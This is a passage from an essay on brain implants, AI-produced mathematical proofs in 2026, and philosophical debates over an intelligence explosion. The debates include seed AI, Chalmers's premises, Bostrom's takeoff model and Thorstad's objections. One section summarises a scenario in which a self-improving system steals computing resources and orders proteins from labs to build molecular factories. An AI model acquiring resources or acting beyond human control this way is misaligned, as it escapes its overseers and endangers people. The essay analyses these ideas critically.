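Both estimates come from Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister's *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), which measures behaviour by how many possibilities a person chooses between in a given time. A very fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or about ten keystrokes a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist's rate is about 10 bits a second. A Rubik's cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, or 65 bits, and a champion who solves it blindfolded memorises it in around five and a half seconds, a rate of about 12 bits a second. The rates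 for other tasks are somewhat lower or higher.

The sensory figure includes every difference that the eyes and other sense organs could signal, even the texture of a wall that nobody is looking at. The behavioural figure includes only what affects what the person does. By the first measure, a scientist takes in a terabyte every couple of hours, even while watching television, but she doesn't gain a library's worth of knowledge from it.

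At 250 words a minute, without breaks, a person could read a terabyte of plain text in a little under 1,300 years. This is somewhat different from both figures because ordinary text is repetitive, so a terabyte of it contains much less than 8 trillion bits of information.

Zheng and Meister predicted that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits a second even with an implant, and that he might as well use a telephone. Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski replied, in *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second* (2025), that the estimate leaves out most of what the brain does, such as continuously controlling muscles. That is a fair criticism of the number as a measure of the whole brain, but it doesn't show that an implant would help someone learn chemistry faster.

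Kurzweil could better reply that the limit applies to existing brains and that his extra cortex would have its own capacity. But the connection would have to be good enough for the brain and the added cortex to think as one. About 200 million nerve fibres join the left and right halves of a human brain, and when surgeons cut them to treat epilepsy, each half can perceive things that the other can't report. Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes, about one for every 200,000 of those fibres.

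Adding knowledge to a brain is also different from saving a file to a disk. Brains store memories by changing the strengths of a great many connections between neurons, and the arrangement differs from person to person. A device that wrote a new fact into someone's memory would have to fit it to everything that person already knew, and nobody knows how to do that.

Even a perfect connection to a computer wouldn't give a scientist understanding. Suppose a chemist has every paper on a new catalyst stored in a chip and can recall any sentence instantly. To understand the catalyst, she must still notice that two papers contradict each other, think of an experiment to show which is right, and predict what the catalyst will do in a reaction nobody has tried. If her brain does this work, it takes about as long as it does now. If a computer does it and sends her the conclusion, she understands it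 about as well as a colleague who reads it on a screen.

Kurzweil's proposal would avoid this only if the computer and the brain were so closely joined that neither was reporting to the other. Then she might understand the catalyst. She would still not have access to all information, because no connection can supply facts that no mind could obtain.

### What implants could do by 2026

The devices people have now are medical. Neuralink reported in January 2026 that 21 people were in its trials, most of them unable to use their hands. The first participant reached about 8 bits a second on a test in which he moved a cursor to targets on a grid, a little slower than the company's engineers using a mouse. In the weeks after his operation, many of the implant's threads slipped out of place, and the engineers had to change the software to make up for the lost signals. A rival company, Synchron,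 avoids opening the skull by inserting its device through a blood vessel, but the device has only 16 electrodes and gives much simpler control.

The fastest results come from decoding attempted speech. In *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis*, Willett, Kunz and colleagues (2023) used a computer to turn activity in a woman's motor cortex into text as she tried to talk. Motor neurone disease had left her unable to speak intelligibly. The same year, in *A high-performance neuroprosthesis for speech decoding and avatar control*, Metzger, Littlejohn and colleagues did the same for a woman who had lost her speech after a stroke. In *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis*, Card, Wairagkar and colleagues (2024) decoded speech more slowly but with far fewer mistakes.

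| Trial | People | Electrodes | Words a minute | Words wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Willett and colleagues | 1 | 128 used for decoding | 62 | 24% |
| Metzger and colleagues | 1 | 253 | 78 | About 25% |
| Card and colleagues | 1 | 256 | About 32 | Under 3% |
| Ordinary conversation | | | About 150 | |

These come to between 3 and 7 bits a second at one bit per character, compared with about 12 for ordinary speech. They matter a great deal to people who couldn't otherwise talk to their families, but a healthy scientist would communicate faster by speaking.

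All of these devices read signals out of the brain. Cochlear implants send signals in, and about a million people have received them, but they restore hearing rather than deliver ideas. *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall* (Hampson, Song and colleagues, 2018) describes the closest thing to an artificial boost in memory. The patients had epilepsy, and doctors had already placed electrodes in their brains for diagnosis. The researchers recorded the patterns in the hippocampus when a patient remembered an image correctly, then stimulated the hippocampus with similar patterns. Scores on memory tests rose by about 35 per cent.

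This is impressive, but the patients were few, and epilepsy often damages memory, so the device may have partly restored an ability that healthy people already have. No published trial has shown that an implant makes a healthy person more intelligent. Surgeons have little reason to try, because opening the skull risks bleeding and infection, and a healthy volunteer could get most of the benefit from a laptop.

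### Catching crumbs

However implants develop, most scientists may never merge with machines. Ted Chiang wrote about such scientists in "Catching crumbs from the table", a one-page story that *Nature* published in June 2000. It takes the form of a journal editorial. Enhanced people, called metahumans, exchange their findings directly from brain to brain, and no ordinary human has submitted original research to the journal for 25 years. Human scientists now interpret the metahumans' work by studying translations of their papers, reverse-engineering their devices, and scanning their laboratories from a distance.

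Parents in the story can have a child who will become a metahuman, but they must then either keep the child from metahuman culture or watch it grow into someone they can't understand. The editorial ends by encouraging its readers not to feel intimidated, since humans no more intelligent than they are invented the technology that made metahumans possible.

Chiang's scholars can at least assume that the work they study is correct. Mathematicians who received a large body of work by a non-human author in October 2026 first had to check whether it was correct.

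### 722 manuscripts

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. The manuscripts form 372 families of related results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI didn't publish the prompts.

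OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 mathematics manuscripts a day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 more. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Alex Townsend of Cornell University told Retraction Watch he wasn't surprised to see one mistake spread through several papers, and that the company should have announced the computer-verified manuscripts first.

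Three withdrawals out of 722 is a low rate mostly because no one could have checked much in a day. At one week each, checking the remaining 719 would take one specialist about 15 years of work. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 close to his own field, number theory. He thought seven were of interest, and a computer had verified only one. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, though he thinks some proofs contain errors that may be serious, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

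Evidence from other OpenAI papers supports both halves of that prediction. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that a checking program called OSVerify found a significant mistake in each of eleven of the company's preprints on major problems. OpenAI's own reviewers had missed these mistakes, and outside experts confirmed them. The main conclusions still held after the mistakes were corrected.

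AI models used as referees can share the author's blind spots, much as merged scientists would. In another case from the same notes, the mathematician Nie used AI to prove a conjecture that had been open for more than 55 years. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI checked an early draft in twelve rounds and found nothing wrong. OSVerify, running on an older OpenAI model, then found an error that affected three places. These cases don't show how often OSVerify misses errors, but twelve favourable reports from similar reviewers can be much weaker evidence than twelve independent ones.

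The most reliable check is Lean, a programming language in which a computer can test every step of a proof. A small program called the kernel applies fixed logical rules and rejects any step that doesn't follow. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written the kernel separately in several languages, because a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in the others. Infobae reports that about 42 per cent of the main results in the October release came with a Lean version.

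Lean confirms that a proof establishes the statement in the file, but people still have to make sure that it is the statement they care about. In September, OpenAI published a written solution and a Lean proof for a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge showed that the two don't match. Hansen thinks the Lean code probably does solve the problem, but by a different argument from the one in the paper. If so, anyone who studied the paper to learn why the result is true was not studying the proof that Lean checked.

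A correct proof can also prove less than its publisher claims. In October OpenAI claimed to have shown that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists in the strict mathematical sense. It gave the 1,147-page text to a committee of five physicists, who at first kept it private. After its release, the physics blog post *The Shepherds Release the Flock* objected that the material advertised as a completion of the Standard Model contains no Higgs field, which the Standard Model needs. A proof checker can't detect that kind of mistake because the error is in how the result is described, not in the logic.

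The most extreme example came in November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. He had produced the proof with Anthropic's model Claude, and it consists of some 17 million lines of Lean. Within a day, the organisations behind Lean and its main mathematics library certified it as correct, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). But nobody yet fully understands it, as James Maynard of Oxford noted in International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

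That includes Alpöge. He had adapted a method from a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting, using a calculus technique that works there but not for whole numbers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he replaced the technique with a chain of transformations, and that Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end, and warned that his account of Claude's part "might make zero sense".

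Months of close work with a chatbot is roughly the mild form of merging that Altman described, and it gave Alpöge a famous theorem without much of the understanding that usually comes with one. An implant wouldn't have changed this. At a million bits a second, it could have sent him the whole proof in about an hour and a half, if the lines average 40 characters, but he already had the file.

Mathematicians can use a result before they understand it. According to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), the number theorist Dongryul Kim told the Financial Times that OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a major problem in geometry, had spared him several technical difficulties. His work now relies partly on the proof, but he said he didn't know whether anyone understood it, and it had yet to pass expert review.

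Others have begun the kind of interpretation that Chiang described. In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) searched 38 of the 372 families for lemmas and methods that people could use elsewhere, and listed where each seemed to come from and what might be wrong with it. Xie calls the judgements of novelty provisional.

Mathematicians could do more than tidy up after the machine. Klainerman points out that Niels Henrik Abel proved in the 1820s that no general formula of the usual kind solves equations of the fifth degree, and that mathematicians have largely forgotten his proof. They still use the theory of Évariste Galois, who explained the result through the symmetries of an equation's solutions. Klainerman hopes to use AI proofs as raw material for better ideas too. He is much angrier about the release itself, which he calls hostile because it left mathematicians to do the checking and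 explaining. One of them, Hugo Duminil-Copin, said the release had "annihilated" his field.

Chiang's scholars never catch up, but the early signs in mathematics are more encouraging. One of the October manuscripts took 49 pages to prove a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. Within weeks, Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that he had reduced the argument to half a page, according to Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann*. Alpöge estimated that a written version of his own proof would run to about 60,000 pages, but he expects it to shrink too. "I bet most is unnecessary in the end", he said, according to Landymore (2026) in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

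## The intelligence explosion as a philosophical argument, 2001–2024

Mathematicians can catch up with a machine only if it doesn't soon build a far better one, and Good thought it "unquestionably" would. Academics largely ignored his 1965 paper, and the people who took up the idea mostly wrote about it in internet forums and popular books. Between 2001 and 2024, a few of these writers and several philosophers turned his few lines into an argument whose premises critics can test one at a time.

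### Seed AI

In 2001 Yudkowsky, then in his early twenties, described a "seed AI", a program that could understand and rewrite its own source code without first being as intelligent as a person. It might speed up one routine, then use the time saved to study and improve a harder one. Its programmers would do most of the work at first, and the program would gradually take it over.

Good's machine has to surpass people before the explosion starts, but a seed AI could start improving itself while still far less intelligent than they are. Chalmers accepts that this could happen in principle, though he doesn't find it obvious that anything less intelligent than a person could do it.

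Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute to bring the singularity about sooner. In 2001 he called this the "Interim Meaning of Life", a phrase the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) quotes in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He later decided that a carelessly built seed AI would probably be a catastrophe, and the institute, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, turned to preventing one.

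The AI systems of the 2020s are neural networks, whose abilities lie in billions of numbers set by training rather than written by engineers. Neither people nor the network can read these numbers the way a programmer reads source code. Such a system can help researchers design and train its successor, but it can't simply find a slow routine in itself and fix it.

### What a mind gains by reinvesting

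Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, asks how much a mind gains when it uses its thinking to improve its thinking. He begins with the nuclear reactor that Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron led, on average, to 1.0006 new ones, so their number doubled after about 1,150 rounds. This took two minutes because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons emerged late. If the prompt neutrons, those released immediately, had averaged 1.0006 on their own, the number would have doubled in a tenth of a second.

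Yudkowsky says he isn't arguing by analogy, but the distinction is useful. An AI whose improvements depend on new chip factories is like Fermi's reactor because its feedback loop includes a slow step, but an AI that could improve by rewriting its software or using more of the world's existing computers would have no such step, at least until those improvements ran out.

He describes three possible outcomes. In a "fizzle", performance rises only with the logarithm of effort. With logarithms to base ten, a machine that puts 1,000 units of effort into improving itself gains 3 units of performance. If it adds those 3 units to its effort, the total gain rises only to 3.001, and further rounds add almost nothing. In this world, people could build copies of John von Neumann, but the copies would achieve less than he did because the easy discoveries are gone. Millions of them would accomplish little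 more than one, so employers would keep hiring humans.

In a "combustion", machines take over the world's thinking gradually. The whole economy grows faster, but people have some chance to react.

In an "explosion", a single system improves itself using what it can reach quickly, including computers that it rents or steals. By the time it has used these up, it is clever enough to predict how proteins fold. It emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, and uses the results to build molecular factories and then much faster processors. But DeepMind's AlphaFold, a specialised program with no general intelligence, largely solved the folding problem for single proteins in 2020. Nobody has gone from predicting how proteins fold to building molecular factories, so the later steps look much harder than protein folding.

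### One machine or a whole economy

Yudkowsky roughly attributes the combustion view to Hanson, though he notes that Hanson hadn't confirmed this was fair. The two had argued about it in a long series of blog posts in late 2008. Both expected thinking machines to transform the world. Yudkowsky thought one system might suddenly leave everyone else behind, a process he called "foom", while Hanson expected growth to spread across many firms and countries.

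Hanson's main evidence was economic history. By his estimates, the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years among foragers, every thousand years or so among farmers, and every fifteen years after industry took hold. Machine intelligence could bring another jump, after which, Yudkowsky reports, Hanson expected the world economy to double in between a month and a year. That is extraordinarily fast, but the whole economy would be growing. Farming and industry spread because people copied and traded, and Britain industrialised first without taking over the whole economy.

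Hanson also pointed to Douglas Engelbart, whose laboratory developed the mouse, hypertext and shared on-screen editing in the 1960s. Engelbart deliberately attempted recursive self-improvement by building tools meant to help his team make better tools. The laboratory's inventions changed computing, but it never gained a large lead over the rest of the world. Yudkowsky replied that a mouse speeds up only a small part of an inventor's work, and that the hard thinking still took place in brains Engelbart couldn't improve.

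Yudkowsky drew his own evidence from human evolution. Natural selection didn't take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so he saw no sign that each gain in intelligence was much harder than the last. People have since developed farming, science and computers without being able to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. He argued that a machine that could do both should grow faster than any human economy has.

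In a post announcing the 2013 paper, Yudkowsky makes a more careful point about brain size. Brains use a lot of energy, so evolution enlarges them only when the benefit of the extra tissue outweighs the energy it uses. The growth of human ancestors' brains therefore suggests that extra tissue was becoming more valuable, presumably because the wiring had improved. That growth doesn't show how much more intelligent a mind becomes when its size doubles.

 

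The evidence from evolution is hard to apply to research because natural selection tries changes blindly over thousands of generations. The time it took is a poor guide to how many engineers a similar gain would need. Hanson's evidence is limited because ordinary human brains did all the inventing in his data, and an intelligence explosion would change that.

Whether one laboratory could get far ahead depends largely on how well it can keep its advances to itself. Suppose it does 1 per cent of the world's useful AI research, and its machines double its output. If all its discoveries leak, the world's research speeds up by 1 per cent and nobody gets far ahead. If the laboratory keeps them secret and needs little from outside, its own progress might double, and the next doubling would build on that.

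### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers's 2010 paper is less concerned with who would get there first than with whether anyone would. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" for superintelligence. His argument runs as follows:

1. There will be AI, within centuries.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ within decades.
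3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ within decades.
4. So there will be AI++, within centuries.

Each line of Chalmers's argument holds "absent defeaters", meaning unless something stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers present the argument in a talk and complained, in an article for the technology think tank IEET, that Chalmers wouldn't define his terms. The published paper does define them. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise.

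Chalmers deliberately chose a slow timeline. He wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat better than even.

Chalmers's main argument for premise 1 is that the brain is a machine, and that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Roger Penrose denies that any ordinary computer could do this, because he thinks the brain relies on unusual quantum processes. Chalmers replies that engineers could then build a machine that uses those processes. John Searle objects that a simulated brain might have no real understanding. For this argument Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour alone, since a machine that acted superintelligently would transform the world whether or not it understood anything.

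Chalmers also argues that if evolution could produce human intelligence without foresight, engineers should be able to do it faster. Carl Shulman and Bostrom pointed out that our existence doesn't show that intelligence was easy to evolve. Even if it almost never evolves, only creatures on the rare planets where it did can ask the question. Chalmers thought this objection serious enough to make the evolutionary argument secondary in his 2012 reply to critics.

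Premise 2 depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Having a baby, the usual way of making a human-level intelligence, isn't extendible, because getting better at reproduction doesn't produce more intelligent children. Brain simulation isn't extendible either, because a perfect copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. So his best argument for premise 1 involves a method that doesn't directly support premise 2. He answers that simulated researchers, running fast and in large numbers, would help people find an extendible method. Programs and learning algorithms are generally extendible, and it would be a strange coincidence if they stopped improving exactly at the human level.

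### The assumption that carries the weight

For premise 3, Chalmers supposes that the first AI+ is more intelligent than its creator by some amount δ. If every machine can create another that is more intelligent by at least δ, the series eventually passes any level. If δ is a proportional increase of 10 per cent, it would take 49 generations to multiply intelligence a hundredfold.

The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that the gains might shrink so quickly that the series approaches a ceiling. Chalmers replied that his definitions rule this out, because every step must be at least δ. His reply is logically correct, but it doesn't show that the steps will be that large, so McDermott's objection becomes a reason to doubt that each machine can take the next step.

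That claim rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, the idea that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He considers this the most crucial assumption in the argument, and supports it by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. The difference in their design ability was relatively small, he says, yet Turing designed the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing important.

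Thorstad makes two good objections. The example comes from the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available, so it can't show that returns will stay high through many rounds. The example also depends on treating intelligence and design ability as the same thing. Some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer, and Turing's computers couldn't design anything.

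In another defence, Chalmers argues that designers don't have to improve a machine in small steps. They can see a promising design that is quite different from the current one and leap to it. This makes them less likely to get stuck, but it doesn't establish how large the gains would be.

A teacher in one of his audiences at Berkeley suggested a parody in which a superteacher is someone who can teach better than any existing teacher. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better ones, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Few people would believe this. A teacher who is 10 per cent better doesn't necessarily produce pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching, and human brains limit what the pupils can learn. The parody doesn't refute Good, because machine designers can change the brain as well as the lessons, but it shows that Good's wording alone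 can't establish that an intelligence explosion would follow.

A journal published 26 commentaries on Chalmers's paper. By his count, about four wholeheartedly supported a singularity and seven wholeheartedly rejected it. He was mildly disappointed that none concentrated on the proportionality thesis.

### What could stop it

Chalmers lists several obstacles to an intelligence explosion. Humans may already be close to the highest possible intelligence, may be unable to build anything more intelligent than themselves, or may find that returns diminish soon after they do. He thinks diminishing returns are the most serious obstacle, but adds that a limited gain in intelligence combined with a large gain in speed would have many of the same effects as an explosion. A machine might also improve its own ability in one area, such as programming, without improving the abilities people care about,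 such as making peace.

The defeaters include wars, shortages of energy or money, and decisions by people or machines not to build the machines' successors. Chalmers thinks a lack of will is the most likely defeater. But when he discussed the subject at West Point, the US military academy, the cadets and staff agreed that their government wouldn't prevent the research, since a foreign power might then build the machines first.

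Prinz (2013) thinks the most serious problem for the argument is that human life may end before anyone builds such a machine. Chalmers can accept this, because his conclusion holds only "absent defeaters," and a catastrophe is a defeater. But the more that phrase covers, the less the conclusion predicts. Suppose a machine can't build its successor because there isn't enough electricity. Chalmers admits that this could count either as a defeater or as a sign that the machine never had the ability to build one. Either way, someone planning for the future needs to know whether there will be enough electricity.

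### Bostrom's three forms

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* distinguishes three ways in which a mind could exceed ours. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. At 10,000 times normal speed, it could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, and a dropped teacup would seem to take more than an hour to reach the floor. At a million times normal speed, sending a message around the world would feel as slow as flying there feels to us, so minds this fast might prefer to run on computers in the same building.

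A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds, organised so well that together they far outperform any existing group or individual. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind, and its intelligence is of a vastly higher quality, as a human's is compared with a chimpanzee's. This is close to what Vinge called strong superhumanity.

Bostrom argues that the three forms are equivalent in practice, because any of them could eventually develop the technology to create the others. That seems right for speed and numbers, but either could produce a quality superintelligence only if a much better kind of mind is possible.

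### One machine that takes off and one that stalls

Bostrom also gives a formula for how fast intelligence would rise:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power (O) is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance (R) is the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. Intelligence therefore grows at the rate dI/dt = O/R. This formula is true more or less by definition, so any prediction has to come from assumptions about O and R.

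The most important assumption about O is that the machine eventually does much of the work of improving itself. *Superintelligence 6*, a summary of Bostrom's chapter for an online reading group, calls this the "crossover". If outside effort stays at c and the machine's contribution grows in proportion to its intelligence I, then O = c(1 + I), where I is scaled to equal 1 when the machine contributes as much as everyone outside it.

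In Bostrom's accelerating case, R = 1/I, so improvement gets easier as the machine gets more intelligent. He supposes that people working alone would double its intelligence every 18 months, which makes c about 0.0385 a month. This gives

dI/dt = c(1 + I) × I

The solution, with t in months, is

I = 2^(t/18) / (2 − 2^(t/18))

At 18 months the bottom of the fraction is zero, so I becomes infinite.

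With the same effort, a machine stalls if R = I², because each doubling of intelligence makes the next unit four times as hard to gain. Its growth rate is then dI/dt = c(1 + I)/I². The table also includes an intermediate case, where R stays at 1 and growth is close to exponential.

| Intelligence reached | R = 1/I | R = 1 | R = I² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 7.5 months | 10.5 months | 23.5 months |
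| 10 | 15.5 months | 3.7 years | 91 years |
| 1,000 | 18 months, less a day | 13.5 years | 1.1 million years |

In the first month, all three machines improve by 7 or 8 per cent. An observer would have trouble telling them apart, although one will reach infinity in a year and a half and another won't improve tenfold within most people's lifetimes.

Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days, and moderate if it lasts months or years. He thinks one or the other is likely. His own example lasts 18 months, so it counts as moderate.

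### Does improvement get easier?

Bostrom bases R = 1/I on Moore's law. If roughly constant effort kept doubling the capacity of computers, each additional unit of capacity must have become easier to gain. Thorstad replies that the effort was far from constant. By 2014, sustaining Moore's law took 18 times as much research as in 1971. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* raises a similar doubt. In many industries, production doubles faster than costs halve, which suggests that growing effort explains much of the improvement.

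This correction matters less than Thorstad suggests. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 multiplies the number of transistors on a chip by about three million. If effort rose only 18-fold, the effort needed for each additional transistor still fell enormously. Recalcitrance would be roughly 1/I^0.8 instead of 1/I, and with the rest of Bostrom's model unchanged, growth would still reach infinity at a finite date. Thorstad's case therefore depends much more on his other objection, that three million times as many transistors don't make a computer three million times as intelligent.

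Bostrom gives other reasons to expect low recalcitrance. A new human-level machine could quickly read a vast library, or its owners could move it to much larger computers. A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* asked why a machine that could read so fast wouldn't already have read most of the internet on its way to human level. The history of language models supports this objection, because developers trained them on huge amounts of internet text long before the models approached human ability. The gain from more hardware is also limited, because a company can move its program from a small computer to all of its computers only once.

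### Chollet's octopus

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, attacked the idea of a self-improving mind in a 2017 essay. He argued that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture. A human brain in an octopus's body would probably not survive for long, and children who grow up without human contact don't learn to speak. Most people with exceptional IQs have fairly ordinary careers. In his view, much of our intelligence lies outside our heads, in books, tools and institutions. Civilisation as a whole builds the next AI, so improving one brain wouldn't speed up that work much.

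Several of Chalmers's commentators had made similar points about bodies and culture. Chalmers answered that engineers could give an AI a robotic body and surround it with other intelligent systems. Culture could also be necessary without being all that matters. Chimpanzees raised in human homes don't learn to talk, though children in the same homes do, so the brain makes a large difference. Still, if a machine needs a civilisation's tools and experiments, it can't improve much faster than it can get new tools and run new experiments.

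Chollet also pointed to science, which already improves itself, since discoveries lead to better instruments and computers that help scientists discover more. The number of scientists has grown exponentially too. Yet he thought progress in fields such as physics had been roughly steady, because discoveries get harder to make and large research communities spend more time communicating.

Scientific progress, like Kurzweil's curve, has no good unit, but suppose Chollet is right. If maintaining the same pace takes twice as many scientists every 20 years, a century of steady progress requires 32 times as many. Universities can train human scientists only so fast, but money could buy machine researchers directly, as in Solomonoff's model, so research effort might grow much faster than it ever has. Chollet's trend implies that progress can accelerate only if discoveries generate a great deal of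 new effort, but it doesn't rule out machines providing that effort.

### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

Thorstad argues that proponents predict extraordinary growth across many orders of magnitude without comparably strong evidence. He doesn't claim that an intelligence explosion is physically impossible. He called their growth assumptions "implausible" in a 2022 working paper, *Against the singularity hypothesis*, but "undersupported" in the published version, and the milder word suits his arguments better.

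He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. The easiest fish are caught first, and even a better angler still has to catch the difficult ones. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Rich countries increased spending on agricultural research by more than 60 per cent between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent.

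This is strong evidence that ideas usually get harder to find, and Thorstad notes that many models of runaway growth already assume it. An explosion remains possible if research effort grows faster than the difficulty. Economists have since tried to estimate which grows faster.

Bottlenecks are a separate problem. If a program takes 100 hours and a tenth of its work can't be sped up, making everything else a thousand times faster still leaves it taking slightly over 10 hours. Improving AI also depends on mines, factories and power stations, any of which could hold up the rest. Yudkowsky answers that an intelligent system, unlike the uranium in a reactor, would look for ways around whatever slows it down. Sometimes it would find one, perhaps by designing software that needs fewer chips. But every workaround takes time, and to show that a takeoff of hours or days is unlikely, Thorstad needs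 only one important step that has no quick workaround.

He also points to physical limits. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and pushing more energy through a circuit eventually overheats it. But these limits apply to today's chip technology. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so physics must allow much more efficient hardware for thinking.

### Thirty-three million times as intelligent

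Thorstad's most interesting objection is that intelligence may grow much more slowly than its inputs. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become about 33 million times as intelligent, which he finds hard to believe. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, where exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

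But whether a gain is linear depends on the scale. Chess players use Elo ratings, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one. If a program gains 400 points every decade, its rating rises linearly, but its odds against its original version rise exponentially, by about tenfold each decade.

Thorstad invites proponents to produce a measure that shows exponential improvement. The odds of winning at chess are one such measure, but they can't help much, because nobody knows whether they correspond to the ability to design a better machine. Chalmers had noticed the underlying difficulty, which is that for almost any measure of intelligence on which his own argument succeeds, somebody could choose a logarithmic measure on which it fails.

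*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* argues that the biggest problem with Bostrom's book is that it says too little about the nature of intelligence. If intelligence is many abilities with no common scale, a sentence such as "each machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last" may have no definite meaning. Daniel Dennett also suspected that any measure humans devised would reflect human concerns. Chalmers replied that such a measure would at least capture something humans care about.

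Chalmers had prepared a better answer, a version of the argument that doesn't mention intelligence. It requires an ability, possibly programming, that lets a system create systems with more of that ability, which can then do the same. That ability must also be linked to another that matters to people, such as solving scientific problems. If both conditions hold and nothing intervenes, the second ability will explode along with the first.

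This avoids the need for a single scale of intelligence, but each ability then needs its own evidence. Better programmers may well create better programmers, and perhaps better scientists. Chalmers thinks the link is much less plausible for happiness, though he suggests a good enough designer might create happy systems without being happy itself.

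## Would a superintelligence be godlike or all-knowing?

If some ability did grow explosively, its growth would still have to stop somewhere. People who talk of a godlike machine assume it would stop only when the machine knew everything and could do anything. The singularity's best-known proponents have often used religious language but have seldom meant it that literally.

### Benevolent gods and "Not yet"

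Vinge's 1993 essay mentions "benevolent gods" while discussing whether engineers could build rules of good behaviour into a superhuman machine. Vinge asked readers to imagine a willing slave with 1,000 times their abilities, which could grant every safe wish and still have 99.9 per cent of its time free. People would live in a universe they "never really understood", full of such gods, and he thought he might wish to become one. He called this a wonderful dream, but he had just argued that competitors would build machines without the rules. The owner would also get fairly modest help. If the slave works 1,000 times as fast as its owner and spends 0.1 per cent of its time on his wishes, it does about as much for him as one full-time human servant.

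The essay ends by quoting the physicist Freeman Dyson's remark that God is what mind becomes when it has "passed beyond the scale of our comprehension". By that definition, whether a mind is a god depends on who is trying to understand it. A person may already be a god to a goldfish, so a god in this sense need not be all-knowing.

At the end of the 2009 documentary *Transcendent Man*, Kurzweil answers the question of whether God exists with "Not yet". Skepticblog's *The Immortalist* (2011) describes the line as funny, presumably meaning unintentionally funny. An Infobae journalist insists that it was not a joke and interprets it as a claim that technology is approaching the omniscience, omnipotence and omnipresence of the traditional God. Kurzweil was more careful in print. Cannon's *Ray Kurzweil and the Postsecularization Hypothesis* (2014) quotes a passage from Kurzweil's 2005 book in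 which evolution moves towards our conception of God but never reaches it. This fits Kurzweil's doubt that anyone could get infinite knowledge from a finite world.

The novelist David Brin came closer to a literal claim when, in his comment on Vinge's idea, he imagined our descendants "living almost like gods, with omniscient knowledge and perception" (Brin, 1998). But he was describing what a good parent might picture for the grandchildren, and he gave no argument that anyone could achieve it.

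### A religion for engineers

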